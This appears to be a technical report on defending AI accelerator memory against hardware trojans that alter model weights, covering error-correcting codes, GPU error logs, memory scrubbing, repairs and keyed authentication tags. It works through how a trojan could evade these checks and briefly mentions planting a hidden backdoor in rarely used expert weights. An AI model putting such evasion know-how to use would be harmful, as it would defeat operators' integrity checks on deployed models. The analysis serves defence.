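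Quadratic codes also can't correct errors, which is a serious drawback for memory. Gay and colleagues use a newer family, the Rabii–Keren codes, which are robust and can also correct small errors. They tested these codes by disturbing the clock of an FPGA while it ran encryption circuits, collecting a million faults for each design. In a small version of the AES cipher, 12 check bits for 64 data bits left 0.018% of faults undetected, and the decoder miscorrected another 6.6%. A second code layered on top caught 94% of those failures. With 28 check bits, no fault went undetected and one of the million was miscorrected.

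These results provide little evidence about trojans that choose which changes to make. Disturbing the clock is an imprecise way to cause errors, and in the small AES circuit it damaged about nine symbols at a time.

### Codes with a random number inside

Cramer and colleagues' algebraic manipulation detection codes (AMD codes, no relation to the chip company) go further, because they hold even if the attacker knows the data. The encoder adds a fresh random number to each block. In the simplest version, the code stores a value s as the triple (s, x, x·s), where x is random. An attacker adds a to the first part, b to the second and c to the third. The decoder multiplies the first two and compares the result with the third, so the change passes only if

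x·a + b·s + a·b = c.

If a isn't zero, exactly one value of x makes this true. The attacker doesn't know x, which has q possible values, so the chance that it is true is 1/q, whatever s is.

This version triples the storage. Cramer and colleagues reduce the cost by splitting the data into d pieces, s₁ to s_d, that share one random number. The last part becomes

x^(d+2) + s₁x + s₂x² + … + s_d x^d,

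and a change passes with a probability of at most (d + 1)/q. For binary data the highest exponent has to be odd, so an even d calls for the next exponent up and a bound of (d + 2)/q. To protect a one-megabyte message so that tampering succeeds at most once in 2^128 attempts, the construction adds fewer than 300 bits, where earlier ones added nearly two megabytes.

For a 32-byte block, the extra bits take up a larger share of the storage. Cramer and colleagues prove that a code of this type with a failure chance of 2^−κ needs about 2κ extra bits. With the two extra bytes in HBM, the guaranteed failure chance could therefore be no lower than about 1 in 256, and the construction above, with 8-bit numbers, guarantees only 34 in 256. With four bytes and 16-bit numbers, the bound becomes 18 in 65,536, or about 1 in 3,600. A CRC is far better at catching random damage but gives no protection against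 a pattern chosen to evade it. Gay and colleagues add that a true random number generator is expensive to build and needs its own protection from tampering.

The guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot read the stored value and can change it only by adding something to it. Reading matters because the stored value includes x, and anyone who reads x can recompute the last part for new data. A trojan in the memory or on the wires can break both conditions, since it can read the block and overwrite it with a valid one that the trojan's designer prepared earlier. No code without a key detects this, because the decoder receives a valid codeword. With a linear code, forcing every bit to 0 also produces a valid codeword, unless the memory's designer has inverted some check bits to catch a dead bus.

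Non-malleable codes provide a weaker guarantee within this limit. In *Non-Malleable Codes*, Dziembowski, Pietrzak and Wichs (2010) require only that a modified codeword decode to the original message or to something unrelated. They built such a code against attackers who alter each bit separately. Some restriction on the attacker is necessary, because someone who can process the whole codeword can decode it, change one bit of the message and encode it again.

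### Tests on on-chip networks

The closest thing to a practical test of these ideas comes from networks-on-chip, which carry packets between a processor's cores. A router there is in much the same position as a trojan at point C, since it handles encoded data between an encoder and a decoder it doesn't control.

One approach combines an ordinary code with a changing assignment of bits to wires. *Mitigation of Hardware Trojan Attacks on Networks-on-Chip* (Frey, 2015) adds four check bits from a (15,11) Hamming code to each 32-bit unit of a packet and shuffles the bits inside the router. A key sets the arrangement, and each router derives its own key from tiny manufacturing differences in its circuits and from the traffic that has passed through it. The trojan's designer can't tell which wire will carry which bit, so a pattern that is a codeword in one arrangement will usually fail the check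 in the next.

I think most of the benefit comes from the shuffling. Like the (7,4) code, the (15,11) code has no spare strings, so a decoder that repairs every nonzero syndrome never reports an uncorrectable error. Four check bits can cover only 11 of the 32 bits. That suits the trojans Frey tested, which attack the destination address and the markers at the start and end of a packet, but it would leave most of a payload of weights without a code. *A hardened network-on-chip design using runtime hardware Trojan mitigation methods*, a journal paper on the same method, reports that up to 70.1% more packets arrived than with other defenses when a trojan controlled the destination address.

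Boraten and Kodi criticize an earlier scheme by Yu and Frey, which combined error correction on each link with a reshuffling of its wires. The scheme assumes that a trojan controls only a few wires. They write that if the trojan controls more than two, the Hamming code fails and the data are corrupted.

Their own design encodes sensitive packets with AMD codes and leaves the rest to a CRC. The table compares the encoders they synthesized.

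| Encoder | Data bits | Added bits | Delay | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-DED, packet | 204 | 9 | 0.33 ns | Detects all 2-bit errors |
| CRC-32, packet | 204 | 32 | 1.09 ns | Detects all errors of up to 3 bits and bursts of up to 32 |
| AMD code, packet | 204 | 34 | 3.83 ns | Misses any change at most 1 time in 9,362 |
| SEC-DED, small unit | 64 | 8 | 0.24 ns | Detects all 2-bit errors |
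| AMD code, small unit | 64 | 16 | 1.95 ns | Misses any change at most 1 time in 26 |
| AMD code, header | 23 | 14 | 1.31 ns | Misses any change at most 1 time in 32 |

In a simulated 64-core chip, encoding whole packets slowed the network by less than 1% on average. The encoders drew about ten times as much power for whole packets and about three times as much for the 64-bit units. Boraten and Kodi say that the design will detect any malicious alteration. That claim is too strong for the 64-bit units, where a trojan could get through once in 26 attempts. Repeated attempts would expose it fairly soon, but those odds might be good enough for an attack that needs to succeed only once.

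The larger problem is in one of their own scenarios, where a compromised router snoops on passing packets, copies one and readdresses the copy to another core. They expect the header's AMD code to expose the altered address. But a router that can read the packet can also read the random number inside it and use that number to compute a valid code for the new header.

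## Whether error logs and memory scrubbing give operators a signal

Error logs don't record trojans that act outside the checked part of the data path or write valid codes. But a trojan that changes stored weights without changing their check bits makes the decoder compute a nonzero syndrome, and so does one designed to write valid codes if it sometimes writes invalid ones. Whether operators notice depends on how the hardware reports the syndrome and how many ordinary faults it reports at the same time.

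### From the decoder to the operator

If a trojan changes a few bits of a stored block in an HBM3 stack, the on-die decoder tries to repair the block on the next read, and the severity pins signal to the controller whether the repair succeeded. The controller then runs its own check. The chip's designer decides how much of this information reaches software.

Operators can read error counts on NVIDIA GPUs with the command-line tool nvidia-smi. According to NVIDIA's manual, it shows how many DRAM errors the GPU has corrected and how many it could not correct, each as an aggregate count and a volatile count. The aggregate count covers the GPU's whole life, and on Ampere and newer GPUs nobody can clear it. The volatile count restarts when the driver loads. On Linux, the driver by default unloads whenever no program is using the GPU, so the volatile count can restart with every job.

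Uncorrectable errors also produce numbered driver messages, called Xid errors, in the server's system log. According to NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics*, Xid 48 reports an uncorrectable error. Xid 94 means the GPU contained the error, so only the programs using the bad data had to stop, and Xid 95 means the GPU failed to contain it. Xid 63 and 64 show whether the GPU managed to record that a faulty row of memory needs replacing. The operator can also read the number of replaced rows over a separate management connection that bypasses the server's operating system.

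Fleet monitoring then gathers these records from many servers. *Removing Obstacles before Breaking Through the Memory Wall* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in nineteen data centers that use HBM2 accelerators. A small management processor on each server's motherboard collects the memory errors, and engineers retrieve its logs once a day. One log lists every address with corrected errors and the number at each, but not when they happened. Another records the time of each error, but new entries can overwrite old ones because the processor has little storage.

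### What operators don't see

Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at the University of Illinois. They write that the system does not log individual single-bit errors, because the error-correcting code has already fixed them. However, NVIDIA's manual shows that the GPU does count them. The handbook *ML Engineering* reproduces the error counts for an A100 with 177 corrected DRAM errors and one row replaced because of them. Corrected errors don't normally produce a driver message, and Cui and colleagues took their error data from driver messages.

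The counter gives a total for the whole GPU, without addresses or times. An operator who reads it every minute can tell roughly when an error happened, but not where in memory.

According to a software patch quoted in Phoronix's *Linux 6.9 Adding AMD MI300 Row Retirement Support For Problematic HBM Memory*, AMD's MI300 accelerator reports each uncorrectable error separately but reports corrected errors in batches. The operator sets the batch size. If it is large, a trojan that caused a handful of corrected errors would not trigger a report.

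Repairs made inside the memory are even harder to track. A DDR5 chip doesn't report them to the controller on a read. An HBM3 stack does, but NVIDIA's manual defines its counter only as correctable errors detected in the DRAM, so it is unclear whether the counter includes repairs by the stack's own decoder. If it doesn't, the on-die code could correct an altered weight thousands of times a day without changing any count the operator can read.

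None of the logs described here records which weights were stored at a faulty address. To find out, the operator would need a separate record of where the software placed the model in memory.

Operators also have little reason to look closely at corrected errors. Crusoe's *Understanding GPU HBM Memory Health and Row Remapping*, a cloud provider's support page, recommends monitoring them as an early sign that a cell may be failing. NVIDIA's guide to memory errors does not cover corrected HBM errors.

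### How often memory fails on its own

Wu and colleagues followed more than 60,000 HBM2 stacks in about 15,000 accelerators for 27 months and counted 466,236,831 corrected errors. HBM2 has no on-die error correction, so the count includes many errors that an HBM3 stack would repair before they reached the memory controller.

Ko and colleagues summarize the study as a mean of 35 errors per device per month, where a device is a single DRAM die. At eight dies per stack, there were about 480,000 dies, which averaged 36 errors each per month. An accelerator with four stacks had about 1,150 errors a month, or 38 a day. Reading "device" as a whole accelerator would understate this background error rate by a factor of 32.

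Ko and colleagues also compare uncorrectable error rates, giving 5,600 per billion device-hours for HBM2 and 90 for the HBM3 in Meta's Llama 3 run. The HBM2 figure seems to combine errors that programs ran into with errors that memory scrubbing found, which together come to about 5,565 per billion die-hours. The 3,334 errors that programs ran into come to only about 350 per billion die-hours. Meta's figure counts only errors that interrupted the job, so on a similar basis HBM3's error rate looks about four times lower than HBM2's, rather than sixty times lower.

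The errors were spread less evenly than the averages suggest. Only 808 stacks, about 1.3%, had any corrected errors. The 466 million errors came from 10,817 cells, about 43,000 per cell, so most are repeat readings of the same faulty cells.

Cui and colleagues provide the best figures for newer memory. The 608 H100 GPUs they studied had 24 uncorrectable memory errors in 146 days, or one per 88,768 GPU-hours. The A100s had one per 283,271 GPU-hours. These totals include pairs of single-bit errors at the same address, which NVIDIA's driver treats as uncorrectable. Such pairs account for 7 of the 24 errors on the H100s and 33 of the 34 on the A100s.

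Meta's 72 interruptions in 54 days work out to one per 295,000 GPU-hours, about a third of the H100 memory error rate at Illinois. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a memory error doesn't always interrupt a job.

Uncorrectable errors also commonly occur without warning. *Cordial* (Gu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 10,000 Huawei accelerators, examined 5,209 memory rows in which a running program hit an uncorrectable error, and 95.6% of those rows had no earlier warning. An operator therefore can't treat the absence of earlier, smaller errors as evidence of tampering.

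### What would stand out among 16,384 GPUs

Take a cluster as large as Meta's, with 16,384 GPUs, and assume that its memory fails at the rates in these studies.

| Event | Source of the rate | Expected per day |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected errors | Wu and colleagues, HBM2 | 620,000 |
| Cells with their first corrected error | Wu and colleagues, HBM2 | 14 |
| Stacks with their first corrected error | Wu and colleagues, HBM2 | 1.1 |
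| Uncorrectable errors in running programs | Wu and colleagues, HBM2 | 4.4 |
| Uncorrectable errors | Cui and colleagues, H100 | 4.4 |
| Job interruptions from HBM3 | Meta's run | 1.3 |

The 620,000 corrected errors a day come from a small number of faulty stacks, and one newly broken cell can add tens of thousands. In a cluster of this size, about 880 stacks would have errors at some point in the 27 months, averaging 700 a day each. If each stack's daily count typically varied by as much as its average, the cluster's total would vary by about 21,000, and a trojan would need to cause about 60,000 extra errors in a day to stand out. The real variation is probably larger, because many stacks have errors for only part of the time. If the errors were independent of each other, the total would typically vary by only about 800 from day to day, and an extra 2,400 would stand out.

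Counting newly affected stacks works much better. With a mean of 1.1 a day, six or more on one day would happen by chance about once in three years. A trojan that caused one corrected error in each of six previously clean stacks would therefore stand out, even though six extra errors would not be noticeable in a total of 620,000. The per-GPU counters are enough for this check if the operator compares each GPU with its own earlier counts.

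The method would miss a trojan that affects one stack, because the operator would see only one new faulty stack, which happens every day anyway. A trojan built into every chip of a design would be obvious if it acted everywhere at once, so its designer would want it to act on a few machines or spread its activity over months.

The HBM2 rates are a rough guide to current hardware. On-die correction should leave far fewer visible corrected errors in an HBM3 cluster, which would make an extra one easier to notice. Cui and colleagues' data don't include counts of single corrected errors, so they can't show how large that reduction is.

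### Constant errors and rare ones

A trojan that causes a detected error on every read is the easiest to find. Suppose it keeps one bit of a stored weight flipped, and the processor reads that weight 20 times a second. If the controller's error-correcting code repairs the flip each time, this one address produces 1.7 million corrected errors a day, almost three times as many as the whole cluster in the example.

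Operators already look for such floods, which they call error storms. Wu and colleagues tried defining a storm as anywhere from 10 to 30 corrected errors on a server within a minute. At the lowest threshold, about 26% of servers with a storm had an uncorrectable error in a running program, compared with 16% of servers without one.

On an NVIDIA GPU, the driver would intervene before many corrected errors accumulated. The second corrected error at the same address counts as uncorrectable, and the GPU marks the row for replacement. If the memory controller uses a CRC, which detects errors but can't correct them, the first corrupted read stops the program. Either way, the weights are protected, and the operator sees what looks like a broken GPU.

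Operators could mistake rare tampering for ordinary faults, but a trojan designed without knowledge of the error-correcting code would seldom succeed at that rate. At the error rate in Meta's run, the cluster has about 40 uncorrectable errors in 30 days. The standard deviation is about six, so up to 19 extra errors a month, or three standard deviations, would not look unusual. If each extra error is a failed attempt to replace a block with random data, the attacker can make about 19 attempts a month. A SEC-DED controller misses one in 240, so the attacker could expect about one success a year. A CRC misses one in 65,536, so a success would take nearly 290 years on average.

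One randomly replaced block a year is of little use to an attacker, so ordinary faults mainly hide trojans that seldom trigger the check. A trojan might hold a valid pattern for one version of a controller's code but run on a machine with a slightly different version. Its first few attempts would then fail and appear as uncorrectable errors in a month that already has 40.

Corrected errors are a weak signal even for ordinary faults. Wu and colleagues tried to predict uncorrectable errors from the daily number of corrected errors in the same bank, with alarm thresholds of 500 and 1,000. The predictor's F1 score averaged about 20%, where 100% means no missed cases or false alarms. A model trained on the history of corrected errors did no better. Only 11% of the faulty banks they analyzed had both kinds of error.

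### Telling a trojan from a defect

The operator can tell a defect from a trojan by moving the data and checking where the errors then occur. A defect affects particular cells or wires, whereas a trojan may target particular weights or an address that its designer chose.

| Test | Defective cells | Trojan that targets certain weights | Trojan that targets an address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the same weights at a different address | Errors stay at the old address | Errors move with the weights | Errors stay at the old address |
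| Put other data at the old address | Errors usually continue | Errors stop | Errors continue |
| Replace the row with a spare one | Errors stop | Errors continue | Errors continue, unless the trojan acts on the old row's own cells |
| Check other GPUs from the same batch | Errors in different places | Errors in the same weights | Errors at the same address |

Errors that follow the weights to a new address are the strongest evidence of a trojan, because a worn-out cell cannot affect weights that are no longer stored in it. Checking whether the errors stop when different data are written to the same address is less reliable. A leaking cell may lose a stored 1 but not a stored 0, so errors from an ordinary defect can also disappear when the data change.

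Comparing error addresses across GPUs from one batch can be just as convincing. An H100 with 96 GB of memory holds three billion 32-byte blocks. If 1,000 GPUs each had one faulty block at a random position, the chance that any two shared a position would be about 1 in 6,000, so even two matching addresses would deserve attention.

Real faults aren't completely random, though. Wu and colleagues found that errors were more than four times as common in columns 7, 15, 23 and 31 of a bank as in other columns, and suspected electrical interference between neighboring wires. This pattern would raise the chance of a match by about 60%, though the chance would still be small. Errors in the same column on many chips are not evidence of tampering, because a harmless design weakness produces them too, but matches in the exact block are stronger evidence.

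The pattern of errors within a memory bank is a less useful signal. In half of the faulty banks in Wu and colleagues' data, the errors came from a single cell, and in another 29% they followed one or two columns. Gu and colleagues found that uncorrectable errors mostly cluster in neighboring rows, most strongly within 128 rows. A trojan that changed random locations across a bank might look unusual, but one that changed a few neighboring weights, as an attack on a network's last layer would, could look like a common fault in one row. A trojan designer who has read these studies could also copy the usual patterns.

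All of these tests need the address of each error, and the batch comparison also needs many machines. The logs in Wu and colleagues' study record these addresses, so a fleet operator with similar logs could do the comparison, but a customer who rents a few GPUs and sees only the total error count could not. The operator also has to know where each server stored the weights, since two servers can store the same layer at different physical addresses.

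### How repairs remove the evidence

Operators normally respond to a memory error by getting the machine back to work. NVIDIA's *Row Remapping* describes the usual repair on Ampere and later GPUs, in which the GPU replaces a failing row with one of the spare rows in its bank. After a reset, every read of the old address goes to the spare row for the rest of the GPU's life.

The operator has to end every program on the GPU before the reset, so the weights in its memory are lost. After the reset, software can no longer reach the suspect cells. This doesn't matter if a cell was worn out, but if a trojan caused the error, the operator can no longer examine the altered block or test the row with other data.

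If a trojan survives the repair, the next step is to replace the GPU. NVIDIA's *RMA Policy* sets out when a GPU qualifies for return to the manufacturer. The GPU raises a failure flag when an uncorrectable error hits a row that it has already remapped, when a bank has used up its eight remappings for such errors, or after 512 such remappings in total. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool then confirms the result. An error that recurs at the same address after the cells have changed is one of the signs of tampering in the table above, and under this policy it is a reason to return the GPU. If someone at the vendor or one of its suppliers planted the trojan, the return sends the evidence to a company that may be involved.

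Other companies follow similar rules. Meta's *row_remap*, part of its fleet-monitoring software, treats a pending or failed remapping as a memory defect that calls for a reset or a replacement. Huawei's *HBM Bit ECC Fault* attributes uncorrectable errors found during scrubbing to failing memory chips. According to the Chinese version of Huawei's guide, the system records the address, tries to isolate it and isolates it fully after a restart, without any action from the operator. Huawei's *One-Click On-Chip Memory Stress Test/Diagnosis* recommends using a spare part once 64 pages have been isolated because of multi-bit errors.

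Repairing machines that log many corrected errors may help prevent uncorrectable ones. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) describes servers with software that automatically repaired any machine with more than 100 corrected errors. On those servers, uncorrectable errors were 69 times rarer than corrected ones, compared with 25 times in an earlier study of other servers. Uncorrectable errors can also cause long outages. Cui and colleagues describe a double-bit error on an H100 that kept a server out of use for 19 hours.

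Memory repairs can also make a GPU fail a security check. Some NVIDIA servers use attestation, in which a GPU reports signed measurements of its hardware and software so that a customer can check that nobody has altered it. On certain Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA can repair the memory by permanently switching off a faulty channel, which changes the measurements. NVIDIA warns in an advisory that GPUs with this repair fail attestation under some older drivers, and that the failure may come from the repair rather than a security breach. Newer drivers accept the change. An investigator has to check whether the GPU has been repaired before drawing conclusions from such a failure.

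An operator could keep most of the evidence at little cost by saving some data before each reset:

- the driver messages and error counters
- the contents of the faulty block and its neighbors, where software can still read them
- the part of the model that was stored there
- the production batches of the GPU and, if known, its memory stacks

At the Illinois rate, a 16,384-GPU cluster has about 130 uncorrectable errors a month, so setting aside every affected GPU would remove almost 1% of the cluster each month. It would make more sense to save the data from every error and set aside only the GPUs whose errors recur after a repair or match errors elsewhere.

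### What memory scrubbing does

Logs record errors only when something reads the memory, and memory scrubbing adds regular reads. *Scrub Control* (Jose, 2025), the Linux kernel's guide to scrubbing, defines it as reading each location, correcting the data if necessary and writing the corrected data back. Patrol scrubbing works through the memory in the background when the memory is otherwise idle, and on-demand scrubbing covers a range that the user selects. Where the hardware allows it, users can change the scrubbing speed or turn scrubbing off to make programs run faster.

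Either the memory controller or the DRAM chip can scrub memory. DDR5 chips do this with a function called error check and scrub. The chip reads its cells, corrects single-bit errors, writes the corrected bits back and keeps error counts that the rest of the system can read. HBM3 stacks have a similar function.

| | Scrubbing by the controller | Scrubbing inside the DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Data and the controller's check bits, over the normal path to the processor | Data and the on-die check bits, inside the chip |
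| What it counts | Errors that the controller's code finds | Errors that the on-die code finds |
| What it reports | The same kind of log entry as a normal read, with an address on Huawei's accelerators | Error counts, which the system has to collect |
| What it writes back | The controller's repair, if its code can correct errors | The chip's own repair |
| Who designs it | The processor's designer or a supplier | The memory maker |

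Scrubbing also differs between accelerators. Huawei's controllers scrub the HBM during operation. NVIDIA's manual mentions a scrub while the driver is starting. No model is in memory at that point, so this scrub can't find a change to its weights.

### What scrubbing misses

Scrubbing finds a change only if the stored data and check bits disagree, so it misses tampering at points A and D, as well as any valid codeword that a trojan has written into the cells.

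The DRAM's own scrubber can't detect a trojan between the two checks (point C), in the base die or on the interposer, because it never sends data out of the chip. The controller's scrubber can, because it reads over the same path as a normal program. But a trojan that changes only some reads could still escape detection, for example by staying inactive when reads arrive in strict address order while memory traffic is low. Scrubbing in a random order, mixed in with normal reads, would make this harder.

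Scrubbing can also make an error permanent. In the first section's (7,4) example, two flips left 0111010 in memory, and the decoder wrongly flipped a third bit. If this happens on a normal read, the program gets the wrong data, but the memory still holds 0111010. The next read then produces the same wrong result and adds another corrected error to the count. A scrubber instead writes the wrong repair back to memory.

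| Step | Stored word | Syndrome on the next read |
|---|---|---|
| Original codeword | 0111100 | 0 |
| After flips at positions 5 and 6 | 0111010 | 3 |
| After scrubbing | 0101010 | 0 |

The memory now contains a valid codeword for the wrong data, 0010 instead of 1100. Later reads trigger no errors, and the only trace of the change is one corrected error in the log.

The chance that scrubbing makes a tampered block look valid depends on the code. An HBM controller with SEC-DED treats about 0.4% of randomly replaced blocks as single-bit errors. If it scrubs such a block, it writes the replacement back with valid check bits, and the log contains one corrected error instead of one for every read. A controller with a CRC can't make this mistake because it doesn't correct errors.

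Wrong repairs inside the DRAM do less harm because they match only the on-die code. If a DDR5 chip's decoder miscorrects a double error and the scrubber writes the result back, the chip's own check will no longer detect an error. The controller's check bits are on separate chips and still don't match, so the controller can detect the error the next time it reads the block, unless its decoder also miscorrects it.

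Another weakness of the DRAM's scrubber is that the memory maker designs it, along with the decoder and error counters. A memory maker that planted a trojan in the cells could also make the scrubber skip the altered rows or leave them out of its counts. A clean report from the chip is therefore weak evidence that its manufacturer didn't tamper with it. The controller's scrubber normally comes from another company, so it is more useful against a dishonest memory maker, but neither scrubber helps against a dishonest processor designer.

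### The case for scrubbing

Scrubbing still finds errors that running programs don't encounter. In Wu and colleagues' data, scrubbing found uncorrectable errors in 37,010 cells, while running programs hit them in 2,192. A few faulty columns account for many of the 37,010, and the scrubber may have counted the same fault on several passes, but most of these errors would have stayed hidden until a program read the cells.

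The same applies to weights that a model seldom uses. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each piece of text through only a few of many groups of weights. If one group handles only rare inputs, its weights may go unread for hours. An attacker who wants a hidden backdoor might prefer such a group, because a change there has little effect on normal answers. Without scrubbing, error correction would not check the altered block until an input needed it.

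The controller's scrubber would reach the altered block within one cycle. If the trojan flipped one bit, a controller with SEC-DED would restore the right value and log the address. Larger changes that left the check bits alone would nearly always appear as uncorrectable errors, and the operator could reload the model before anyone used the altered weights.

Frequent scrubbing uses little bandwidth. Reading 288 GB once a day takes about 3.3 MB/s, and reading it every hour takes 80 MB/s. Wu and colleagues put the bandwidth of a single HBM2 stack at about 256 GB/s, so the hourly scrub would use about 0.03% of one stack.

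Scrubbing also makes errors easier to interpret because it reads each block at a steady rate, whereas a program may read one address thousands of times and another not at all. Operators can count scrubbing errors by address and compare the counts between GPUs of the same batch. Scrubbing detects only changes that leave an invalid codeword, so a skilled attacker would still avoid detection, but a crude trojan or a failed attempt to write a valid codeword would appear sooner than in the logs of running programs.

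## Memory integrity with a secret key

Scrubbing and error logs reveal tampering only when the stored data and check bits disagree, and a trojan whose designer knows the code can keep them in agreement. On one view, only a check with a secret key therefore counts as memory integrity. *SecDDR* (Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues) defines integrity as assurance that trusted software on the trusted processor wrote the data and that no adversary has modified them since. The codes in HBM can't give that assurance.

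### How a keyed tag works

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that the memory controller computes from the data and a secret key, then stores beside the data. On each read, the controller computes the tag again and rejects the block if it doesn't match the stored one. The key stays on the processor, for example in a special register, as Lee and colleagues describe. Without the key, a circuit in the memory can read every tag but can't compute the right one for new data.

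A toy version shows why. It uses arithmetic modulo 11, where numbers wrap around after 10. The key is a pair of secret numbers, r and s, and the tag for a weight w is

t = r·w + s.

With r = 4 and s = 7, the weight 3 gets the tag 4 × 3 + 7 = 19, which is 8 modulo 11. Suppose a trojan reads the 3 and the 8 and replaces the weight with 5. The matching tag is 5r + s, which equals 8 + 2r modulo 11. All eleven possible values of r are consistent with the 3 and the 8, and each gives a different tag, so the trojan's guess is right 1 time in 11.

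A b-bit tag has 2^b possible values, and without the key all are equally likely, so a forged block has a 2^−b chance of passing per try, even if the attacker knows the formula. The AMD codes from the section on valid codes also use a secret number, but they store it in the memory, where a trojan can read it.

If the controller reused r and s for every weight, an attacker could work out both numbers from two weights and their tags. Practical designs use a block cipher or a keyed hash instead, and include the address in the calculation. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues write the tag as H_k(data, address), where k is the key. Including the address exposes a trojan that copies one row of cells into another, like the simulated one described earlier.

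### What fits in HBM

The controller's two bytes per 32-byte block could hold a 16-bit message authentication code (MAC), and a forged block would pass the check 1 time in 65,536. A CRC of the same size misses random damage equally often, but a MAC also limits changes chosen by a trojan's designer to that rate.

A system that already uses a CRC loses little by replacing it with a MAC, because the controller can still repair the same errors as before. It does lose the CRC's guarantees for small errors, since a CRC catches every single-bit error, while a 16-bit MAC misses one in 65,536.

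Whether a 16-bit check is enough depends on how many failed attempts the attacker can tolerate. In the earlier example of a 16,384-GPU cluster, an attacker hiding failed attempts among ordinary errors would need nearly 290 years on average to get past the check once. If the attacker targeted a hundred such clusters and needed one success in any of them, the average wait would fall to about three years.

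Longer tags can fit without extra memory if one tag covers several blocks. Four neighboring blocks together have eight spare bytes, enough for a 64-bit tag over all 128 bytes.

| Tag | Data covered | Chance that a forgery passes | Storage, as a share of the data | Reads needed to use one 32-byte block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 32 bytes | 1 in 65,536 | 6.25%, already present | 1 |
| 32 bits | 64 bytes | 1 in 4.3 billion | 6.25%, already present | 2 |
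| 64 bits | 128 bytes | 1 in 18 quintillion | 6.25%, already present | 4 |
| 64 bits | 32 bytes | 1 in 18 quintillion | 25%, in ordinary memory | 2 |
| 64 bits | 4,096 bytes | 1 in 18 quintillion | 0.2%, in ordinary memory | 129 |

The last column matters for programs that read scattered data. It matters less for weights, because a processor normally reads a weight matrix from one end to the other and needs the neighboring blocks anyway. For weights, the fourth row has the highest overhead. It would use 72 GB of a 288 GB accelerator's memory and add about 25% to the memory traffic, because every four blocks need one extra read to fetch their tags. A tag for every 4,096 bytes would use about 560 MB on the same accelerator and add 0.2% to the traffic.

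Computing the tags also takes time and circuitry. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues assume 40 processor cycles for encryption and the MAC, or 12.5 nanoseconds at their clock speed, which is short compared with an HBM read of several hundred cycles. Keeping up with the memory's bandwidth is harder. Lee and colleagues warn that fast memory requires many cryptographic engines in parallel, which use significant area and energy.

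*SecDDR* uses figures for an encryption engine that handles 53 gigabits per second in 0.15 square millimeters on an old 45-nanometer process. AMD says its MI455X reads memory at up to 23.3 terabytes per second, so encrypting all of that data would take about 3,500 such engines. At 45 nanometers, they would fill roughly 530 square millimeters and draw about 520 watts. AMD makes the MI455X on 2- and 3-nanometer processes, which would cut both figures steeply, and the accelerator's power limit is 2,500 watts. The added area and power would be substantial but don't look prohibitive, particularly for a MAC without encryption, which can need far fewer cipher operations.

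### Sharing space with error correction

Server memory has more room for a tag than HBM. A DDR4 module with error correction stores eight bytes of check bits with each 64-byte line, which is the size of a typical tag. Using all eight for the tag avoids extra storage and traffic, but leaves the controller no check bits for repairing errors. A failed tag shows that something in the line is wrong, but not where.

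*Synergy*, a design that combines reliability and security, keeps parity bits in ordinary memory so that the controller can correct errors. When a tag fails, the controller assumes that one chip is faulty, rebuilds that chip's share of the line from the parity, and tests the tag again. It repeats this for each chip until the tag matches. The parity takes up storage and adds memory traffic whenever the processor writes.

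*SafeGuard*, an earlier design by Fakhrzadehgan and three colleagues, removes that cost by fitting the tag and a small correcting code into the same eight bytes. This works because a code needs proportionally fewer check bits over longer words. Ordinary server memory splits a line into eight 8-byte words, each with eight check bits. A single code that corrects one flipped bit anywhere in the line needs only 10 bits, which leaves 54 for a tag.

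Two HBM blocks together have 32 check bits. The same arrangement would leave 22 of them for the tag, for a forgery chance of about 1 in 4 million. The controller could still repair a bit flipped in a wire or via, which the on-die code never covers.

*CSI:Rowhammer*, a 2023 design, instead repairs errors by searching. When the tag fails, the system tries candidate bit flips one after another, recomputing the tag each time, until it matches. The tag must be long because every candidate is another chance for a wrong match. A 64-byte line with a 64-bit tag has 576 single flips and 165,600 double flips to try. Even if the system tries them all, a forged line would pass only about once in 111 trillion attempts. With HBM's 16-bit tag, trying the 272 single flips alone would raise the chance of a forged line passing to 1 in 240, the same as for a SEC-DED code.

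*Revisiting Residue Codes for Modern Memories* (Manzhosov, Hastings and colleagues, 2021) frees up space with a different code, which stores data as multiples of a fixed number and identifies errors from the remainder after division. One version uses 80-bit words that can each hold 69 bits of data. Only 64 of those bits are needed, which leaves 40 spare bits in a 64-byte line. Storing a cryptographic hash in them lowers the chance of a successful Rowhammer attack to 2^−40.

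A hash without a key would be enough against Rowhammer, because the attacker can't control the bit flips precisely enough to keep the hash valid. It would not stop a trojan, which could compute a new hash for the altered weights. The same is true of the low-overhead checksums that some researchers have proposed for neural networks, such as the sum of a row of weights, or a parity bit in place of each weight's least significant bit.

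Lee and colleagues describe a way to strengthen the parity version by encrypting the weights together with their parity bits. If the cipher encrypts sixteen weights at a time, changing any part of an encrypted block turns all sixteen into noise, and the chance that all sixteen parity bits still match is 1 in 65,536. The method needs no extra memory, but each weight loses one bit of precision.

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), available in commercial servers, protect a virtual machine from the host server's software. In the mode with cryptographic integrity, the processor stores a keyed 28-bit tag for each 64-byte line among the error-correction bits, next to a code that can still repair errors. A forged line passes the check 1 time in about 268 million.

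### Old data with valid tags

A MAC doesn't show whether data is current. Suppose an operator finds a flaw in a model and loads a corrected version at the same addresses with the same key. A trojan in the memory that kept some of the old blocks and their tags could return those instead. They would pass the controller's check, because the tag depends only on the data, the address and the key. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues list a memory module with a trojan as one way to carry out this kind of attack, called a replay attack.

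The traditional defense against replay is an integrity tree. The processor keeps a counter for every line of memory, raises it on each write and includes it in the tag, so an old tag no longer matches. The counters take up too much space to keep on the processor, so they go into memory, where a trojan could replay them too. The processor therefore protects groups of counters with a second layer of counters, those with a third, and so on, until the last layer is small enough to stay on the processor. A trojan in the memory cannot roll back that last layer, known as the root.

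An accelerator with 288 GB of memory has 4.5 billion 64-byte lines. If 64 counters fit in a line, the layers shrink as follows.

| Layer | Lines | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Counters for the data | 70 million | Memory |
| Second layer | 1.1 million | Memory |
| Third layer | 17,167 | Memory |
| Fourth layer | 269 | Memory |
| Fifth layer | 5 | Memory |
| Root | 1 | Processor |

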